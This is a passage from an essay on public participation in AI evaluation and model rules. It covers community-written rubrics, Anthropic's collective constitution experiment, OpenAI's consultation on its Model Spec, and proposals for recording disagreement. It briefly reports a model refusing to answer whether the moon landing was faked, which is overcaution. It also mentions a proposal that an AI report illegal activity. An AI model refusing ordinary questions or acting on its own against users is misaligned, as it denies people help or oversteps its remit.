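Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation conflicts with the economics of software. A company profits by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, but every new place needs new conversations. Johnson and colleagues needed 27 people for six objects. They suggest having a model draft each rubric, asking community members to check it, and holding full workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. This would have saved time on the sari and exposed the problem with the notetaker. But a draft may steer the people who check it, as the snakebite example steered Samiksha's writers.

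### Small groups and disagreement

Nineteen people across five communities is an average of fewer than four per community, and the Hausa alone number in the tens of millions. A group this small can still help identify criteria, because one person can point out that nobody wears a hat in a hospital consultation and others can confirm it. But four people cannot establish what share of a community prefers a blunt answer to a reassuring one, so the group is less useful for deciding how much weight each criterion should get.

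Samiksha partly answers this objection by consulting organisations that hear from many patients. But its 15 question writers were all between 19 and 36, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied at university. No older person wrote any of the questions, including those about caring for older relatives. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) point out in *Power to the People?* that the people left out of participation are usually the worst off, including those who cannot read well or spare the time.

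Larger samples would not settle disagreements within a community. Samiksha's organisations disagreed about whether a chatbot should be slightly optimistic to reassure a patient or give complete facts with references. In Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional dress as typical, while another complained that every picture looked like that and suggested that one in four show a woman from a "modern society". That ratio would resolve much of the dispute, but only if the criterion applied to a set of pictures. For a single answer, the evaluators could keep the disputed criterion and report a separate score for each side. Separate scores are less convenient than one number, but dropping the criterion would hide the disagreement.

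### Who gains

Birhane and colleagues ask who benefits when a community contributes its knowledge. They quote a French poster from May 1968 that begins "I participate, you participate" and ends with "they profit".

Payment to participants varied widely. Johnson and colleagues paid £75 in Britain and 500 rupees, under £5, in India. Peters and colleagues paid the national minimum wage. Local wages may explain the difference between Britain and India, but a company gains as much from a good rubric for an Indian drum as from one for a British cane.

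Control over later use matters more. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a network in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries built translation tests for African languages. Members chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas, but companies could still use the results without giving anything back. By contrast, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, then refused to share the recordings with companies. They insisted that Māori people build any technology based on the recordings and be the first to benefit from it.

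The Māori example is the best answer to the objection, but if a community withholds its criteria, outsiders cannot check them and a company cannot use them to fix its product. Ochieng and colleagues published their data, which makes their work easy to check and also gives any developer 18,805 annotations for free. A licence requiring companies to publish their scores or pay would be a reasonable compromise, though none of these teams tested one.

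### Who runs the models

A community could write every criterion and still depend on others to carry out the evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines 12 African evaluation projects and distinguishes authority over design from authority over infrastructure, meaning computers, funding and access to models. Africans led the design of eight projects, but only Sunbird AI's work in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project, reached a high degree of independence. Both also controlled their infrastructure. Projects with design authority alone reached partial independence at most.

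This finding is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The individual cases are more informative. In a 2025 exercise run by government AI safety institutes, Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the published reports record no Kenyan institute running a model. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice the errors did not control the judges. Poverty alone cannot explain the absence of model runs, because Canada, a much richer country, has none recorded either. SAfriSenti managed with university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers.

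Four of the five community studies described here included researchers employed by Microsoft or Google. This could be an advantage, since those companies can change a model. It also means the health organisations behind Samiksha, for example, might have to rely on others to repeat the test when new models come out.

### Whether any product changed

None of the five studies reports a change to a released product. Qadri and colleagues leave how to use such evaluations in development to future work. Johnson and colleagues warn that participants may see no improvement in the models people use, and advise researchers to tell them so. Ochieng and colleagues did not test whether better stories would help anyone manage diabetes.

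Samiksha's findings could be applied to a product most directly, because four of its five organisations already run chatbots. However, it tested three general models told to act as a "health expert", not the organisations' own services. One of the organisations could add its first request, "ask for missing details before answering", to its chatbot's system prompt and have the same graders compare conversations from before and after the change. The graders would need to see whole conversations, because a chatbot that asks for details would lose marks on a rubric for single replies.

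## Public input into company specifications

A specification can affect every answer a model gives, whereas a rubric for guide canes affects only pictures of guide canes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. Each company then had to turn about a thousand people's opinions into a few rules and decide what to do where the opinions conflicted.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,002 Americans

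In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on rules that the public had helped to write. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which their recruiting firm's tools did not cover. They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, at a time when only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the sample left out many people whom AI might affect.

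Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, 275 remained. The researchers ruled out "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but the proposal would need serious consideration for an agent that can send emails.

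A program then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement needed a score above about 0.72 to be kept. Suppose 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. Group A was nearly twice as large, so about 76% of all participants agree, but the statement scores 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40) and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86) and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is fair, though the formula lets a large minority block a rule.

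The scoring method does not protect small minorities. If 40 of Group A's 708 members, all from one religious minority, objected to a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.94. The researchers also set the cut-off for a technical reason, to give the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then used Constitutional AI to train one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. In this method, a model revises its answers to follow written principles, and AI judgments based on those principles guide further training.

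About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution gave more weight to objectivity and to access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The two models did equally well at general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. Human raters slightly preferred Anthropic's model for harmlessness, a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

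These differences fit the constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its rules. They also report only one model per constitution, so chance in training could explain some of the smaller differences.

The public's model matched the views of every American political group slightly less well than Anthropic's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. This complicates the survey experiments that score a model by its distance from national opinion, because they would count the weaker match as a failure even though the participants had asked for an impartial assistant.

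### OpenAI's consultation in 19 countries

OpenAI funded ten teams to experiment with democratic methods of gathering public input. VentureBeat reported that many of them quickly found that opinions could shift from day to day and that the right participants were hard to reach. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, larger attempt to compare the public's views with the company's Model Spec.

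OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could give their reasons in their native language, and they did not have to read the Model Spec.

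OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the answers to the same prompts according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% average agreement is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that data. The average also doesn't show whether disagreement was spread evenly or concentrated in a few countries.

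OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the assistant to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method could handle far more responses, but it selected edits that suited one model's interpretation of the Model Spec.

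Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants had not been asked to consider. The higher a rule's authority, the less likely OpenAI was to change it. Summaries of the announcement from the vendor OwnYourAI (*Enterprise AI Analysis*, 2025) and from LLMBase (*OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update*, 2025) describe the outcomes.

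| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | The old wording was open to interpretation |
| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | It could enable political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already favoured this in principle but wanted more research and safeguards |

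OpenAI adopted the change in this table that clarified a rule and refused the one that would have altered its position. It had a good reason to refuse, because someone ranking four answers to one prompt has no cause to think about a million personalised campaign messages. But this also made the consultation a poor way to settle the questions on which the public and the company differed most.

OpenAI's method for gathering public input was poorly suited to finding cultural differences, because the company looked for preferences that participants shared. If most Kenyans wanted one thing and most Dutch people wanted another, the method would not have produced a proposal for either. OpenAI says it wants to study such disagreements later and that it might offer several sets of defaults.

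### What an average rating hides

Besides rankings, OpenAI collected these participants' ratings of what a good answer should contain. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the ratings in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (it should do this). They could also write and rate criteria of their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

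One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. Some criteria required the advantages alone, with no moral or religious commentary. Others required the Islamic context or the drawbacks to women, so no answer could satisfy them all.

The researchers published the full set of criteria and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. Under the short version for Senegal, a response should use a neutral tone, cite advantages, mention gender equality and use simple analogies. This version leaves out the Islamic context, which a reader in Senegal might consider essential. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

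To score an answer against the full set, they add up points for every criterion it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. A criterion's points are

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

The table applies this formula to invented ratings for the man of 28 who is choosing between a job abroad and his ageing parents.

| Criterion | Ratings | Average | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
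| Tells him to put his own wishes first | Eight people give +9, eight give −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Says a son should stay near his parents | Eight people give +10, eight give −8 | +1 | 2 |
| Stays under 300 words | Sixteen people give +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Compares the cost of care at home and abroad | Sixteen people give +4 | +4 | 8 |
| Suggests that he talk to a priest | Its author gives +10 | +10 | 10 |

The raters care most about whether the son's own wishes come first, but that question has no effect on the score. A bitter dispute about a son's duty counts as much as a mild preference for short answers. If the eight people on each side came from different countries, reporting each country's average separately would reveal the split.

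The last row shows a different problem. Participants never saw one another's criteria, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. The formula gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated, so one enthusiast can outweigh 16 people with a moderate preference. A company that used these scores in training would need to show the new criteria to other people first.

The researchers tested the scores on new answers to 140 prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the averaged order on about 75% of pairs.

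Both figures can be correct because averaging removes disagreement. If 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, a score that favours A matches the group's overall preference but contradicts the preferences of 40 people. The 75% is therefore weak evidence of how many people would be satisfied.

Some criteria in the short version also conflict. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, while another requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. There is a strong case for that view, but it is not neutral, and many of the world's parents reject it. One GPT-5 answer received credit for meeting both criteria, although it left the family's belief as a blank to fill in and never said that the relationships were equally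 legitimate.

The answers people are given to rank also limit what their rankings can show. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that the answers models usually generate are too alike to reveal the main differences in values around the world. For the study, researchers deliberately generated more varied answers and collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. OpenAI also asked for a range of viewpoints, but relied on a model to come up with them.

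### Drafting principles from people's reasons

People can prefer the same answer for different reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase in English. A longer one says the words "flurk" and "glooben" are unfamiliar and asks for context. A rater preferred the longer reply because they found the request for English dismissive, but a program given only the rater's choice might infer that people want detail.

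Bell and colleagues start with the reasons people write for choosing one AI reply over another. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, a program groups similar principles, and the model summarises each group. The program then selects the summaries that best predict people's choices. They add principles from the PRISM survey, in which people described how AI should behave before they tried any models. These principles cover matters such as privacy and safety, which seldom come up when someone compares two ordinary replies.

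Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one a program had inferred from choices alone, for themselves and for general use. But models trained on the two constitutions differed little on benchmarks. The comparison also doesn't show that people would prefer the new constitution to one written by a company or a citizens' panel.

The method can handle far more contributors than a workshop, but it can also exclude minority views. For the PRISM statements, the program uses similarity as a rough substitute for consensus. It favours principles close in meaning to many others, so an unusual principle is at a disadvantage even if nobody objects to it. The people who supplied the reasons do not vote on the final text, so a model's misreading of a reason could become a rule.

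### Recording disagreement in the rules

All these methods end with one set of rules. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose keeping some of the disagreement in the document. They have national AI models in mind, with Denmark as their example. Each provision would have one of three labels:

- **Settled:** people have discussed it and no serious objection remains.
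- **Contested:** disagreement persists, so the document contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who proposed each and why.
- **Underdetermined:** the document deliberately leaves the matter open until the context is known, for example when countries' laws conflict.

A provision can be marked as contested only if someone shows that the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a group rather than to individuals. Spain's emergency number could not qualify, because it is a fact anyone can look up. The question of which country's employment law to apply would be underdetermined rather than contested. How strongly an assistant should raise a son's duty to his parents might well be contested.

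The proposal improves on an average of zero and would let outsiders check whether the same group loses every time. But because it requires a disagreement to belong to a group, it excludes people who dissent alone, such as a woman who rejects the views on marriage that everyone around her shares. It also leaves the model's behaviour on contested matters to those who train and deploy it. They could present several views, offer the minority version as a setting, refer the question to a person, or record the minority version and still give everyone the main one.

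Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens who propose rules and a 50-seat committee that votes on the proposals, with developers in half the seats. The process still worked when as many as 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful rules. That result depends heavily on the assumption that every developer acts in good faith. When at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, the typical outcome was nearly perfect with developers in 75% of the seats and a complete failure with developers in 25%. The simulation also treats each rule as objectively harmful or harmless, so it leaves out disputes about values.

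### Who held the veto

| | Anthropic's experiment | OpenAI's consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | US adults familiar with generative AI | People in 19 countries who could read English |
| Who framed the questions | Researchers supplied examples; participants wrote most statements | OpenAI chose the prompts; models wrote the answers |
| Who could reject a rule | Researchers | OpenAI staff |
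| Did participants approve the final wording? | No | No |
| What changed | An experimental model | The Model Spec |

Anthropic's experiment measured a change in a model that the company did not offer to customers. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It has since replaced that constitution. OpenAI credits the consultation with several clarifications in the September 2025 edition of its official document, but its account of the consultation includes no test of whether the edits changed ChatGPT's answers.

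Both companies kept the final decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a public process adopts the rules, publishes them with reasons and can amend them. For private companies, it suggests giving this role to bodies with public duties, such as professional orders, or to industry codes under a regulator's supervision. It warns that without suitable conditions, such constitutions look like ceremony. By that standard, both exercises were consultations, because participants had no authority over the rules. They still had some value, particularly since OpenAI published its data and explained what it had refused.

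Giving the public binding authority over company specifications could be difficult in the United States. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits government regulation of what these documents say. A company could still agree to be bound by a public vote on some of its defaults.

Later consultations in 2026 have not gone that far. OpenAI wrote in March that it was investing in collective alignment, but its release note for the August revision of the Model Spec mentions no new public consultation. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. This group is far larger and more international, but it includes only users, and the report's foreword presents their answers as examples of AI's benefits rather than as proposals for Claude's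 rules.

In September, the political scientist Hélène Landemore, who had advised OpenAI's earlier grant programme, called for a citizens' assembly to address how fast AI develops (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could also decide what an assistant should assume about its users, but a company would have to be willing to accept its decision.
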